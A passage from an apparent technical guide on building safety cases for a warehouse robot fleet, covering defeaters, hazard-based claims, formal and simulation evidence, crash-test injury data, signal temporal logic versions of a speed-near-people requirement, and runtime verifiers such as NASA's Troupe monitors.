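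Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such figures in most cases. Rough judgements of low, medium or high are usually enough to identify evidence that would look the same whether or not the claim was true.

An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim well enough, for example that the developer tested the verifier on an older version of the robot. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of a robot speeding past someone in an encounter where the log records the speed requirement as satisfied. One way to find both is to have a separate team write a "countercase", which argues that the system is *not* safe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters found in public safety cases and could serve as a list of prompts, though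 its usefulness to practitioners hasn't been tested.

When someone finds a defeater, the developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The last option depends heavily on the wording. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a defeater to the claim that monitoring detects all new cyberattacks within a day. It assumes, for the sake of the example, that monitoring would detect some attacks late but miss none, so it treats the remaining doubt as minor. For the warehouse verifier, a late verdict would be a nuisance, but a missed violation would undermine the claim.

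Doubts about the lowest claims also add up. If every step is deductive and these claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each of them. Four claims held with 95% confidence give about 81%. Such numbers are easy to overinterpret. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, all of which could produce implausible results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler approach, which is to report how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved, such as 3 out of 5. This shows how many are still open, but it gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one.

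Assurance 2.0 does not provide a standard way to divide the top claim, so Chen and colleagues set out to develop one. The warehouse argument can use SACE to find the smaller claims and Assurance 2.0 to check that together they are enough to support the top claim.

### The warehouse argument

The developer divides the top claim by hazard. One hazard is a robot moving fast close to a person. Others might include a robot crushing a foot at low speed, a falling load, a blocked escape route and a robot leaving the warehouse. Each would need its own requirement and its own branch of the argument. The table shows only the branch for R1 and the side claim that the list of hazards is complete.

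| Label | Claim | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The fleet is acceptably safe around people in this warehouse. | Top claim |
| G2 | The developer has identified every significant hazard to people. | G0 |
| G3 | The risk from robots moving fast close to people is acceptably low. | G0 |
| G4 | R1 is adequate: if the robots violate it in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the risk in G3 is acceptably low. | G3 |
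| G1 | R1 is met: the robots violate it in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person. | G3 |
| G5 | The verifier is right: it records "satisfied" only if the robot kept to R1. | G1 |
| G6 | The log is complete: it contains every encounter during the 4,000 hours. | G1 |
| G7 | No more than 9 of the 597 inconclusive encounters hid a violation. | G1 |
| G8 | Future encounters will lead to violations no more often than those in the log. | G1 |

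If G5, G6 and G7 are true, G1 follows deductively for the 4,000 hours, because the 3 recorded violations and at most 9 hidden ones are within the claim's limit of 12. Extending this result to the future, as G8 does, is a much bigger step because people may start to behave differently. Even if the fleet stays the same, violations will vary by chance from month to month, and a total of exactly 12 would leave no margin for that variation.

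The claim that R1 is adequate is the easiest to forget, because data from the verifier cannot support it. It also has a serious defeater. Suppose a robot is travelling at 2 m/s and a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. They would close a gap of 1.5 m in 0.43 s, so the robot could hit the person before R1 applied. The developer would have to rule this out, perhaps with a lower speed limit throughout the warehouse. At 1 m/s the same gap takes 0.6 s to close, so R1 would at least apply before they met. G4 is not supported until the developer has dealt with this defeater.

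Under G4, the developer must also justify the rate. If 1 violation in 1,000 injures someone, the permitted rate means one injury in 10 million encounters, or 333,000 operating hours. With all twenty robots running non-stop, that is one injury in just under two years. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the injury is a bruise or a broken leg, and on what the developer could reasonably do to prevent it. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and to replace it the developer would need evidence about how violations lead to collisions and how badly people get hurt at the speeds involved.

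The verifier error that matters for G5 is wrongly recording "satisfied", which hides a violation. This could happen if the verifier used the same faulty distance readings as the policy, since both would place the person too far away. Wrongly recording "violated" wastes time and makes the fleet look worse than it is, but doesn't make the claim false.

Evidence that the log is complete has to come from outside it, for example from ceiling cameras. The claim also has to cover deliberate selection. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures. The developer should therefore state how the 4,000 hours were chosen and account for any hours left out.

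Each claim also depends on assumptions, which the developer should record next to it. For example, G8 assumes that the aisle layout stays the same. Each assumption should have a named person responsible for noticing when it stops being true.

### Contents of the report

The list below combines the documents that SACE produces with material from operation, which SACE doesn't cover. Including every part, even the embarrassing ones, matters more than the order. SACE notes that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. In the warehouse, the developer's managers may sign the report while the workers are exposed to the risk, so the part on residual risk should be written for the workers too.

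| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| 1. Summary and conclusion | The decision the report is meant to support, and a plain statement of whether the fleet is safe enough for it |
| 2. System and version | Robot hardware, sensors, safety controller, policy and verifier, each with a version number |
| 3. Operating domain | Areas, tasks, conditions and people covered, and what the robots do if they leave the domain |
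| 4. Hazards | Every hazard, how the developer searched for them, and why the list should be complete |
| 5. Safety requirements | R1 and the others, with reasons for each number, including 1.5 m, 0.5 s, 0.3 m/s and 1 in 10,000 |
| 6. Argument | The claims and how they support each other, as a diagram and in ordinary prose |
| 7. Evidence | An index of tests, analyses and records, with the date, the system version and the claim each supports |
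| 8. Verifier results | Operating hours, all three verdict counts, gaps in the log, and how the developer chose the period |
| 9. Known violations | For each of the three: time, place, robot, speed, distance, likely cause and what the developer did about it |
| 10. Assumptions | Each assumption, the claims that depend on it, the person responsible and the signs that it has become false |
| 11. Defeaters | Every doubt raised, including rejected ones, with the response and whether it is still open |
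| 12. Residual risk | What could still go wrong, how often and how badly, who is exposed to it and who accepted it |
| 13. Monitoring plan | Safety performance indicators and thresholds, who checks them, and what would make the operator slow or stop the fleet |
| 14. Changes | Differences from the previous report, and which evidence the developer had to replace |
| 15. Sign-off | Names and roles of the author, independent reviewer and accepting manager, any disagreement between them, and the date or event that ends the report's validity |

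## Evidence from before deployment, and what is left for the log

A verifier log begins only when robots and people share the warehouse. Somebody has to decide before then whether the fleet is safe enough to switch on, so much of the evidence must come from models, simulations and tests. Even later, the log cannot establish some claims, including that R1 is adequate.

### Proof on a model

Model checking explores every possible run of a model of the system. It either confirms that all of them meet the specification or produces a counterexample (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The warehouse developer could model the conventional safety controller and check that no sequence of sensor signals leaves a robot moving fast near a person.

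R1's timer has a flaw: it restarts whenever the sensors briefly lose someone. A formal model would expose this if it represented whether a person is present separately from whether the sensors detect them. A model that assumed the sensors never miss anyone would pass, but the proof wouldn't apply to the real sensors. Deep neural networks are hard to analyze with traditional formal methods, so a proof is more likely to cover the controller around a learned policy than the policy itself.

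Yan and colleagues at York write their state-machine models in RoboChart, a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. An engineer rewrites each requirement by filling in a template and links it to a claim in the assurance case. The remaining steps are largely automatic. Software generates the formal assertion, passes it to a model checker (FDR or PRISM) or the theorem prover Isabelle, and replaces any older result attached to the claim with the new one.

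If a check fails, the assurance case records the failure, but the engineer has to go back to the checking tool to find out why. The four case studies are small:

| Robot | Example of a requirement checked | Tool | Assertions | States in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | The chance of a flat battery at each office is below 0.5 | PRISM | 3 | 8 |
| Painting robot | The voltage set point goes to 0 when the power supply is off | FDR | 4 | 7 |
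| Underwater vehicle | The safety monitor never deadlocks | Isabelle | 1 | 5 |
| Maintenance robot | The software always answers a request for an image | FDR | 4 | 25 |

For the mail robot, PRISM searched about 644,000 combinations of conditions for each of eight offices, taking roughly 40 seconds per office, and confirmed that the requirement held for all eight. Although the search was rigorous, the requirement is lenient, because a robot that ran out of battery at one particular office in 49% of cases would also pass. Yan and colleagues' method does not cover whether requirements are adequate.

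Some of the checks also prove less than their wording suggests. In the running example, a robot that detects a dangerous gas must drop a flag. The assertion forbids the software from doing anything else between the alarm and the flag, but a model that froze at the alarm would also satisfy it, so the engineer needs a separate check for deadlock.

The automated steps take less than a second, but an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to fill in each template. Yan and colleagues estimate that writing an assertion by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case takes another one or two. By these estimates, the first pass saves little time. The benefit comes when the model changes, because the software can repeat every check. Linking Isabelle's results to the assurance case is still partly manual.

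R1 would not fit easily. The nearest template requires that if one event occurs, another follows within a given time. It could express "if a person comes within 1.5 m, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s within 0.5 s", but not that the robot must then stay slow for as long as the person is near. None of the four case studies uses this template.

*Model-based Generation of Hazard-driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases*, an earlier York paper by Yan, Foster and colleagues, starts at an earlier stage. Its software generates the claims from a spreadsheet of hazards, causes and requirements. This saves copying but doesn't find missing hazards.

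### Simulation

A simulator can run the actual learned policy through thousands of encounters that would be too dangerous to stage. The developer can sample ordinary traffic, or use a search program to try to find a situation in which the robot breaks R1. Engineers call the second approach falsification. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) does this with simulated people who provoke the robot. A violation found this way is worth investigating, although it may be a quirk of the simulator. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it doesn't cover every case.

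Evidence from simulation depends on the simulated sensors, brakes and people behaving like the real ones. The simulated people are probably the least realistic. If simulated workers keep out of the robots' way, R1 will look easy to meet. The developer can test some of this by staging a few of the simulated encounters with a real robot and a dummy, then comparing the speeds and distances with those in the simulation.

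### Laboratory and site tests

Physical tests measure what developers have to assume in a simulator, such as the stopping distance of a fully loaded robot on a wet floor. They can also cover hazards unrelated to navigation. For example, ISO's test methods for personal care robots include tests of stability, surface temperature, vibration and endurance.

A test supports a claim only if its conditions are at least as hard as those in use, and test designers often choose milder ones for good reasons. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for agricultural robots, includes cardboard boxes among its obstacles. They stand still or move sideways at up to 1 m/s, and each trial has only one obstacle. Passing shows that a robot can stop for a box, but the warehouse developer would still need tests with two people at once, with someone kneeling, and at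 full walking speed.

### Component reliability

Reliability data describe how often a brake, sensor or controller fails dangerously. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 ties safety functions to the current versions of two general standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level. At level d, a function may fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours.

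A log of 4,000 operating hours cannot confirm that the brakes fail only once per million hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one failure in the log is 0.4%, so the developer should expect to see none even if the brakes are a good deal worse than specified. The evidence has to come from manufacturers' tests and from calculations based on the design.

These calculations usually treat failures as random breakdowns, and they give wrong results when one cause, such as dust on every sensor, disables several parts at once. They also barely cover learned components. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people and adjusts the robot's speed accordingly. If such a network misses a kneeling person, no part has broken, so the hardware's failure rate doesn't include the mistake.

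### How people move and how they get hurt

The developer can study people to learn how fast warehouse staff walk, how often they step out from between shelves and whether they override robots that annoy them. The results apply only if the people studied resemble the workforce and behave normally while being watched. Habits also change as workers get used to the robots. Workers who learn that the robots always slow down may start to step in front of them, and a study from the first week would not show this.

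The developer can use crash tests to estimate the risk of injury. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility robot into dummies. The robot weighed 133 kg with a dummy passenger on board. The estimated risk that it would break an adult's shin was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. The adult dummy fell in three trials, and one of those falls would have caused a serious head injury.

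These figures can replace part of the guess that 1 violation in 1,000 injures someone. If a third of collisions at 3.1 m/s break a shin, the guess is right only if fewer than about 1 violation in 330 ends in such a collision. The developer still has to estimate how often that happens, and three recorded violations are far too few to do so.

Dummies also don't react. Paez-Granados and Billard note that a young, healthy person may keep their balance where an older one falls, and that it matters whether the person sees the robot coming. Their single adult dummy represents an average American man, but they cite research that puts the risk of a shin fracture 1.68 times higher for women under 40 than for men of the same age.

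### How a robot can meet R1 and still hit someone

The doubt about whether R1 is adequate, raised earlier for a robot at 2 m/s, also applies at lower speeds. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s when a person comes within 1.5 m, walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The second figure is the speed that safety calculations use when nobody measures how fast people walk, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). If the robot keeps its speed for the half-second that R1 allows, the distance between them shrinks by

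$$(1.5 + 1.6)\ \text{m/s} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 1.55\ \text{m}$$

The robot therefore reaches the person after 0.48 s. They collide at 3.1 m/s, the highest speed in the crash tests. If the impact brings the robot below 0.3 m/s before the verifier's first speed check, the log will show no violation.

That case is a close call, because the robot has only 0.02 s left to slow down. The problem is clearer when somebody steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead. Suppose the robot's brakes engage after 0.2 s and then slow it by 4 m/s every second. After half a second it would be down to 0.3 m/s, exactly as R1 requires. But it would have hit the person after about 0.33 s, while still moving at nearly 1 m/s. The verifier would correctly record "satisfied", and the entry would look like the other 119,400.

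A larger log would not reveal this, since the verifier checks only whether the robot kept to R1. To judge R1 itself, the developer has to calculate how much room a robot needs. Robot engineers already have a formula for this, the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a version that amounts to

$$S = (v_r + v_h)\,t_r + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right)t_s + C + Z$$

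Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>h</sub>* are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other, *t<sub>r</sub>* is the time before the brakes engage and *t<sub>s</sub>* is the time the robot then takes to stop. *C* allows for an outstretched arm and *Z* for errors in measured positions. The second term halves the robot's speed because the robot is slowing down.

With the same brakes, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs 1.5 m before *C* and *Z* are added, so the distance in R1 leaves no margin. At 1.0 m/s the robot needs about 1.05 m, which leaves 0.45 m for *C* and *Z*. This calculation checks the reasoning but doesn't establish compliance, because the formula comes from rules for robot arms and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 excludes mobile platforms.

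With a top speed of 1.0 m/s, the gap shrinks by at most 1.3 m in the first half-second, which leaves 0.2 m when R1 takes effect. The lower speed also means that the robot would hit the person behind the shelf at 0.3 m/s or less. But R1 doesn't guarantee this lower impact speed, because it would also permit brakes that engage later. The developer needs a separate requirement for the braking delay, with tests to support it.

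Contact is still possible because a person who keeps walking covers the last 0.2 m in about a tenth of a second, and R1 lets the robot continue at 0.3 m/s. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the two options under the rules for robots that work near people. Either the robot keeps far enough away to avoid contact, or contact is allowed and the developer limits its force and pressure. R1 is triggered by distance but permits contact, so the safety case also needs force measurements.

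The worst case at low speed is probably a person trapped between a robot and a shelf, because the person can't move away. COVR, a European robot safety project, has published a test protocol for this situation in logistics and manufacturing. *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes the Danish Technological Institute's commercial service for these measurements. The institute also measures braking distances.

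A force test needs a suitable instrument and a justified limit. DGUV's *Test apparatus*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for an instrument that resembles the human body mechanically, and ISO (2023) specifies how to measure the forces and what the instrument must be like. In 2015 NIST, the US standards institute, found that two standards for bumpers on automated vehicles gave force values without identifying the injury research they came from, so a robot could have passed such a test without anyone knowing whether it would hurt a person.

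### Matching the claims to the evidence

In the table, "partly" means that the log can help but cannot support the claim without evidence from elsewhere.

| Claim | Evidence from outside the log | Can the log bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| G0: the fleet is acceptably safe | The claims below it | Only through G1 |
| G2: the list of hazards is complete | Hazard analysis, adversarial simulation, accident reports from similar sites | Only against it, if a violation has a cause that nobody foresaw |
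| G3: the risk from fast robots near people is acceptably low | G4 and G1 together | Only through G1 |
| G4: R1 is adequate | Distance calculation, brake and force tests, crash data, studies of how staff move | No, although the stored distances can show how close people come |
| G1: the robots meet R1 | Proof for the safety controller, simulation, site tests | Yes, if G5 to G8 hold |
| G5: the verifier is right | Staged violations, independent measurements of speed and distance | No |
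| G6: the log is complete | Ceiling cameras, records of when each robot was running | Partly: it can show gaps in recording, but not people the sensors missed |
| G7: at most 9 inconclusive encounters hid a violation | Camera footage, tests of when the sensors lose people | Partly: it identifies the 597 encounters and stores the readings before and after each gap |
| G8: future encounters will be no worse | Tests in varied conditions, repeated studies of staff, control of changes to the fleet and the building | Partly: it can show trends, but only for conditions the fleet has already met |

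## Turning safety requirements into runtime checks

The log can help show that the robots meet R1 only if the verifier's check matches what R1 means. *Runtime Monitoring* (Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige, 2019) divides the work into three steps. Somebody translates the requirement from ordinary language into a formula, software generates a monitor from the formula, and the monitor reads time-stamped values from the system and returns a verdict. The first step is typically manual, and it is where R1 can most easily be mistranslated.

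Every quantity in the formula needs a signal that the monitor can observe. For R1, one of these signals is the distance from the nearest person. Using this distance means that the verifier doesn't have to tell people apart, but it also makes R1 slightly stricter than the English sentence. If one person walks away after 0.3 s just as another arrives, the nearest person may be within 1.5 m for more than half a second, and R1 then applies even though neither person was near for that long.

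### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how things change over time. In its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always" and F means "eventually". LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them, so a robot required to "eventually" slow down after meeting someone could do so a week later and still meet the requirement. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also compare measured values with numbers, as in "speed ≤ 0.3".

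Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from an experimental NASA drone, which must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

$$G(\text{takeoff command} \rightarrow F_{[0,40]}\ \text{altitude} \ge 600)$$

Suppose the command comes at 10 s. If the drone is at 610 feet at 47 s, it has met the requirement for that command. If no reading reaches 600 feet by 50 s, it has broken the requirement. Engineers call this pattern bounded response.

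### Two versions of R1

The RoboChart template that came closest to R1 was a bounded response too. With *d* for the distance in metres and *v* for the speed in metres per second, R1 in this form would be

$$G(d < 1.5 \rightarrow F_{[0,0.5]}\ v \le 0.3)$$

The formula requires that whenever a person is within 1.5 m, the robot's speed is at most 0.3 m/s at some moment in the next 0.5 s. But a robot that slows to 0.3 m/s for an instant every 0.5 s satisfies this however long the person stays. Suppose the robot has a top speed of 1.0 m/s and can brake and accelerate at 4 m/s². In each half-second, it could spend 0.175 s slowing down, 0.175 s speeding up and 0.15 s at top speed. Its average speed would be about 0.75 m/s, two and a half times the limit.

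The formula is also too strict when a person comes within 1.5 m for only a tenth of a second. R1 doesn't apply in that case, but a robot that keeps its speed violates the formula.

The correct version looks back instead of ahead:

$$G(H_{[0,0.5]}\ d < 1.5 \;\rightarrow\; v \le 0.3)$$

H ("historically") means "throughout the past interval". If a person was within 1.5 m throughout the last 0.5 s, the speed must now be at most 0.3 m/s. The dipping robot violates this as soon as it exceeds 0.3 m/s after the half-second mark.

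The verifier can immediately evaluate a formula that looks back. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library that generates monitors from STL formulas and connects them to ROS, a widely used software platform for robots. The library can also convert a formula that looks ahead by a limited time into one that looks back, by waiting until that time has passed. The faulty version of R1 would become "if a person was within 1.5 m half a second ago, the speed has been at most 0.3 m/s at some moment since". It would still be wrong, because the formula also has to use "throughout" for the distance and "now" for the speed.

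If the verifier starts while someone is standing next to the robot, its first window contains a single reading, so the person counts as near "throughout" and the limit applies at once. The programmer should make the verifier wait until it has half a second of data. The verifier also checks only the moments when readings arrive, so with a reading every 0.1 s, the robot described above could go from 0.3 m/s to 0.5 m/s and back undetected between two readings.

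### What a finite run can settle

A verifier has to judge a run before the run ends. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, describes the usual solution, which is to use three verdicts. A formula is violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and open otherwise.

Over a robot's whole working life, R1 can never be satisfied in this sense. After 4,000 hours without a violation, the robot could still speed past someone in the next minute. The warehouse verifier therefore gives verdicts on encounters, which end. Here are some of the readings from one of them:

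| Time since the person came within 1.5 m | Distance | Speed | Does R1 limit the speed? | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.49 m | 0.80 m/s | No | None |
| 0.3 s | 1.20 m | 0.45 m/s | No | None |
| 0.5 s | 1.10 m | 0.28 m/s | Yes | Open |
| 0.9 s | 1.20 m | 0.22 m/s | Yes | Open |
| 1.3 s | 1.40 m | 0.25 m/s | Yes | Open |
| 1.6 s | 1.60 m | 0.50 m/s | No | Satisfied |

If the speed at 0.9 s had been 0.32 m/s, the verifier could have recorded "violated" at that moment.

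Logicians often call an open verdict "inconclusive". The warehouse log uses the word more narrowly, for encounters that have ended but have missing data. The log should use a different word for encounters still in progress, so that nobody counts the two together.

A property is monitorable if every run so far could continue in a way that produces a definite verdict. "The robot always eventually returns to its charger" is not monitorable, because however long the robot has run, it might keep returning or might never return again. Mascle and colleagues cite an earlier set of test formulas in which 44% were not monitorable. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes replacing the verdict in such cases with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. A safety engineer can often take the simpler option of adding a deadline. If the robot must return at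 least every 12 hours and its last visit was 13 hours ago, it has violated the requirement.

R1 is monitorable because a violation could follow any run so far. It also passes a stricter test from *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), which requires that a monitor can detect either every bad run or every good one. A monitor can detect every violation of R1 within a finite time if the readings are correct. The same paper cites a proof that no program can compute the exact three-valued verdict for every formula in expressive timed logics such as MTL. This does not affect R1, because the verifier only has to check the last half-second.

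### Robustness

Robustness is the margin by which a formula holds or fails. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate it with a signal that must never exceed 1.1. If the signal peaks at 1.052, the robustness is 1.1 − 1.052 = +0.048. If it peaks at 1.298, the robustness is −0.198.

In the encounter above, the highest speed in the table while R1 applied was 0.28 m/s, so the margin was 0.02 m/s. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.03 m/s, this encounter might really have been a violation. Storing the margin lets the developer count how many of the 119,400 satisfied verdicts have a margin smaller than the sensor's possible error.

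The standard definition gives odd results for R1 because the formula contains both a distance and a speed. Suppose a person stands 1.48 m from a robot that passes at 0.35 m/s. The speed is 0.05 m/s over the limit, but the person is only 0.02 m inside the zone. An "if… then" formula holds if the first part is false or the second part is true, so its robustness is the larger of the two margins:

$$\max(1.48 - 1.5,\ 0.3 - 0.35) = \max(-0.02,\ -0.05) = -0.02$$

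The result is in metres and suggests that the violation was slight, because the robot would have met the requirement if the person had stood 2 cm further away. That is of little use for judging the robot. RTAMT has an extension that treats some signals as inputs and holds them fixed. With distance as the input, the margin is −0.05, which is how far the robot exceeded the speed limit. If nobody was near, the extension returns infinity, which means the robot met the requirement only because the requirement did not apply. The warehouse log should store this speed margin, and only for encounters.

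### One verdict per encounter

The formula gives a result for each instant, but the claim about R1 is based on the number of encounters. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining the results into one result per encounter. The main difficulty is handling missing data.

The sensors may lose a person who is still there. Someone last seen 0.8 m away who is missing from the next reading, 0.1 s later, has not left the zone. At 1.6 m/s a person covers only 0.16 m in that time. The verifier should therefore treat the distance as missing, not as large, and end the encounter only when it sees the nearest person at 1.5 m or more. If the person doesn't reappear within, say, 5 s, it closes the encounter. The verdict then follows from three rules, applied in order:

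1. The verdict is "violated" if the speed exceeded 0.3 m/s at any instant when complete readings show a person within 1.5 m throughout the last 0.5 s.
2. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive" if any distance or speed reading is missing.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is "satisfied".

The first rule takes priority because missing readings can't undo a violation. If the person disappears from the readings before the half-second mark, the verifier should still record the encounter as inconclusive, since the person may have stayed.

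This also handles the flickering sensor that kept restarting R1's timer. If the sensor loses the person every 0.4 s, every half-second window contains a gap, so the verifier can't establish a violation. But it does record an inconclusive encounter, whereas the simpler timer recorded nothing.

The second rule is stricter than the logic requires. If the sensors lost the person but the robot stayed at or below 0.3 m/s throughout, the robot met R1 wherever the person was. The developer can look for such cases among the 597 inconclusive encounters if the log contains the speed readings.

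Under these rules, a robot commits one violation whether it reaches 0.31 m/s for a moment or drives at 1.0 m/s for ten seconds. Mascle and colleagues separate such cases with a five-valued logic, in which a drone that is unstable only during takeoff gets a better result than one that is never stable. For the warehouse, storing the margin and duration of each violation next to the verdict is simpler.

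### NASA's Troupe rovers

Researchers at NASA Ames have gone from a risk analysis to running monitors on a real machine. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, describes the work, which was part of Troupe, a project to develop a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together.

The researchers first used AdvoCATE, NASA's tool for writing assurance cases, to draw a bow-tie diagram, which shows a hazard in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the controls that should break each path. The hazard was a wrong estimate of a rover's position, which could make the rover hit an obstacle or get stuck waiting for a better estimate. The rover's position sensor is noisy, so its software smooths the readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. Very large errors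 in the readings can still make the filter's estimates inaccurate, so the researchers added one control for positions beyond a fixed threshold and another for changes in position that are inconsistent with the rover's speed, heading and pattern of movement. They initially estimated that both controls would catch 99% of the large errors.

Next they turned the controls into requirements using FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write in restricted English. A sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. One Troupe requirement is that whenever the position quality is critical, the positioning software shall, within 1 second, satisfy "quality is low", which is the next level up. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and has a simulator where the engineer can change the signals and see whether the requirement still holds. An engineer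 who drew the dipping robot in such a simulator would see immediately that it passes the first version of R1.

The position quality requirement is a bounded response, so a rover whose quality switches rapidly between critical and low would satisfy it. This is intended, because the original wording requires a warning only if the quality *remains* critical for more than a second.

The researchers then used two tools to build the monitors:

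- **Copilot** is a language for writing monitors. A companion tool, Ogma, takes the requirements and a list showing which message carries which signal, then produces a complete monitoring application. The resulting C code runs in predictable time and limited memory, and Copilot's compiler can produce a proof that the code matches the specification.
- **R2U2** ran as a separate application that read messages from the rover's other software, turned them into true or false values and checked formulas once per second. This kept its load low. A verifier for R1 would need to run much faster, since a whole encounter can last half a second.

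According to Brat, in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, FRET, Copilot and Ogma are open source, while R2U2 requires a usage agreement.

The experiment used one rover, which stood on a table for the first minute before people moved it around, took it off the table and put it back. The Copilot monitor counted violations of the requirement on invalid locations, and these coincided with unreasonable estimates of position and speed. R2U2 found violations of the position quality requirement only during startup. The ground control software, OpenC3 Cosmos, showed some of the monitored properties live.

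This shows that the tools work together, but it is much weaker evidence that the rovers are safe. The experiment tested monitoring of the position sensor on a rover that people were carrying, and did not test autonomous driving.

People still had to choose the measures, write the requirements in FRET's restricted English and map the signals to messages. The results went only to the ground control screens. Sljivo and colleagues left connecting them to the assurance case for future work, so the monitors' findings could not change the 99% estimate. Even with that connection, the monitors' counts would not be enough to update the estimate. They include only detected errors, and calculating the share caught also requires the number missed.

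Writing down the requirements can be a large part of the work. In one case study in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the system's developers had not formalised detailed requirements, so the researchers had to elicit them before generating monitors that identified violations at run time.

### Verifiers that intervene

A verifier can either just record violations or act on them. Space ROS's guide to the tool *Ogma* leaves the response to the user. One option is a monitor that switches from the complex controller to a simpler, well-tested one when it detects a violation. Schirmer and colleagues take this approach from the aviation standard ASTM F3269.

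*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a verifier that takes control of a small wheeled robot designed to inspect nuclear sites. A separate program, called an agent, reads the robot's lidar and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. Another program sits between the navigation software and the motors. It passes on the speed commands, but replaces them with zero while a stop request is active.

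For the program that passes on commands, Benjumea and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that a model of its logic outputs zero whenever a stop is requested and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. For the agent, they used a model checker that can't handle explicit time limits. The robot was required to stop *immediately*, but the formula they proved requires only that if the agent believes it is too close, it *eventually* believes it has stopped. They acknowledge this limitation, which means that an agent that waited an hour before stopping would also satisfy the formula. An engineer can weaken a requirement in the same way by accident, because FRET defaults to "eventually" when the timing field is blank.

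Benjumea and colleagues then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, moving cones and barrels into its path. It stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These tests support the claim about timing better than the proof does, though only for the situations tested. The verifier and the navigation software shared a lidar and a computer, so they were not fully independent. Benjumea and colleagues also note that stopping isn't always safe, for example next to something hazardous.

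*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends a monitoring tool for ROS 2, the current version of ROS, to long-running commands such as "drive to this point". The monitor can refuse a command before it reaches the software that would carry it out. Once that software has accepted the command, the monitor has to request a cancellation, because blocking progress messages would not stop the robot and would only hide its movement from whoever gave the command. In one simulated test, a robot carrying a box received a command to open its gripper while driving. Without the monitor it dropped the box, and with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and drove on.

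Checking each message before passing it on takes time. In a benchmark with very short tasks, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. The ratio would be much smaller for real robot movements, which last longer. In the simplest configuration, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per task, a delay that a driving robot could probably tolerate.

A verifier that intervened only when R1's formula became false would act too late, because the robot would already have broken the limit. A robot travelling at 1.0 m/s needs 0.375 s to slow to 0.3 m/s, of which 0.2 s is for the brakes to engage and 0.175 s is for slowing down. To reach that speed within half a second of the person's arrival, it has to receive the command within the first 0.125 s. The intervention therefore needs its own, earlier trigger, and the verifier can use R1's formula only to check afterwards whether the intervention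 worked.

If the verifier intervenes, the number of violations in the log is evidence about the policy and the verifier together, not about the policy alone. A log from a verifier that prevented 300 violations and missed 3 would contain the same number of violations as a log from a policy that committed only three without help. An intervening verifier also performs a safety function, which has legal consequences under the Machinery Regulation. For the warehouse, it is probably better to leave the braking to a conventional safety controller and have the verifier only observe, preferably with its own sensors.

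### What each log record needs

A verdict is hard to check without the evidence behind it. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, built a monitor that checks whether pilots and controllers follow radio procedures. It reports each violation with the broken obligation and the observations that show it. One of their test cases is the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which 71 people died. The radio transcript alone does not reveal the deviation, so an investigator also needs the aircraft's vertical motion and the advice from its collision-avoidance system, all in the right order.

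The same applies to the robots on a smaller scale. If the clocks for speed and distance disagree by 0.1 s, the verifier puts the half-second mark in the wrong place. Each encounter record should therefore contain at least these fields:

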